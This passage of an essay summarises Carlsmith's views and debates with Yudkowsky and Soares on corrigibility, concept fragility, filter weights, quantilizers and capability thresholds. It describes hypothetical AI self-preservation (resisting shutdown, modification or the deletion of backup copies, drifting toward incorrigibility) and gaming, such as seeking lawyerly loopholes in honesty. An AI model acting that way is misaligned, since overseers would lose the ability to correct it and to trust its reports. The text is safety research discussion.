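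Carlsmith accepts that the problem is real but points out that it doesn't depend on alien concepts. An AI with exactly our concept of honesty could also look for lawyerly ways to satisfy it. Closing the gap between schmonesty and honesty would still leave the loopholes in honesty itself. He hopes people can identify the most important kinds of rogue behaviour beforehand and limit the AI's opportunities for the rest.

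He also suggests that some flaws would be self-limiting. If an AI pursues profit only because someone instructed it to, a faulty concept of following instructions might weaken its pursuit of profit as well as its restraint, making it less useful rather than more dangerous. This holds only if both weaken together. An AI told to make money legally might understand "make money" better than "legally", because profit is much easier to measure in training than legality.

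A filter also needs the right weight. If the weight is too low, a large enough gain will override the filter. If the filter is absolute, even a slight chance of saying something false may keep the AI from saying anything useful. Carlsmith therefore favours a strong but finite weight.

### Is corrigibility as fragile as value?

Much depends on whether a slightly wrong version of corrigibility would still work. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a good argument that it wouldn't. Such an argument would have to show that a small change in what makes an AI corrigible would probably lead it to seek power catastrophically, even if its behaviour in training stayed the same. Without that argument, the fragility of value doesn't show that corrigible AIs need exactly our concepts, though corrigibility may still be fragile.

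The best candidate starts from a conflict between corrigibility and almost any long-term goal. An AI trying to cure a disease, for example, will usually get further if nobody shuts it down. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Soares sees a deep tension between making an AI capable of original research and making it reliably avoid dangerous plans. He doesn't think it's impossible to resolve, but he thinks most people haven't seriously faced it.

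*Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that most of what people want from a corrigible AI doesn't go against the nature of a capable mind. An AI that wanted roughly what we want would try to acquire those features, as long as it didn't resist modification. Not resisting modification is the unnatural part, and it won't appear without a specific solution. If this is right, developers could be careless about many of the AI's concepts, but they would need to be careful about its concept of being modified. An AI that accepted retraining might still resist the deletion of its backup copies if it didn't count that as a modification.

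One of Carlsmith's readers doubts that filters will hold. This reader expects current training to produce an AI whose planning aims at results, with rules as a thin outer layer. The reader argues that it would be better to aim the planning itself at keeping people in control. That would end the conflict between the goal and the filter, but it would also turn "keeping people in control" into a target, so an AI that searched hard enough could exploit any error in that concept. The reader replies that a roughly correct version may be enough, because the AI would then want to improve it. This could work if the AI would recognise its errors as errors.

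AIs might also become less corrigible over time. A listener at the talk argued that an AI which accepts changes to its values can accept one that makes it less corrigible, while an incorrigible AI will resist being changed back, so over a long enough time all AIs would end up incorrigible. Carlsmith replied that people can counteract this by having corrigible AIs help make the next generation corrigible. That help would have to keep lowering the risk, because a constant 1% chance per generation of permanently losing corrigibility would mean a 63% chance of losing it within 100 generations.

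### What sets the threshold?

In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strange behavior in extreme cases matters because practically every choice is extreme for a superintelligence. It would constantly have options that no person or AI had ever had, much as nearly everything in a modern supermarket would have seemed extreme to our distant ancestors.

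Carlsmith considers this plausible but not inevitable. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly at that level of capability before giving it more freedom. He compares this to getting to know someone well before trusting them with an important job, and then not giving them a mind-altering drug on their first day. Developers could also keep training an AI on the work it actually does, so that fewer of its tasks are unfamiliar.

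This requires time. A questioner at the talk described a company that has just invented a new kind of AI, knows that a rival country stole its previous model, and wants a million copies of the new one in charge of its research within two months. Carlsmith agreed that this would be frightening and that safety methods for the old kind of AI might not work on the new one. He also thinks that relying on superintelligent AIs with alien drives might work but would be extremely dangerous, and he wants earlier AIs to help find an alternative. So he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares most about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes to use for that research.

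How similar an AI's concepts must be therefore depends partly on how far it acts from familiar cases and on how hard it optimises, which developers have some control over. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the "quantilizer", which picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of always taking the top one. In the example with 10,000 plans, about ten are disastrous and the AI ranks all of them at the top. If it picked at random from its best 1,000, the chance of disaster would fall from near certainty to about 1%, with no improvement in its concepts. It would also usually miss the best plan, so a company in a hurry might not want to use a quantilizer.

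The last consideration is whether people can undo the AI's mistakes. If the recommendation system has driven diversity and well-being down to 1, its designers can tell it to pursue those instead, and the total value will recover. This won't work if the community has broken up and its members have left for good. People can rely on watching what goes wrong to discover a difference in concepts only if the errors are reversible. Otherwise, the AI's concepts have to be close enough the first time.

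Greater capability tends to raise all of these demands together, because a more capable AI can search further, do less familiar things and change more of the world before anyone reacts. But a brilliant AI that suggests recipes to a cook who can ignore them needs less precise concepts than a mediocre one that decides which genetically modified mosquitoes to release.
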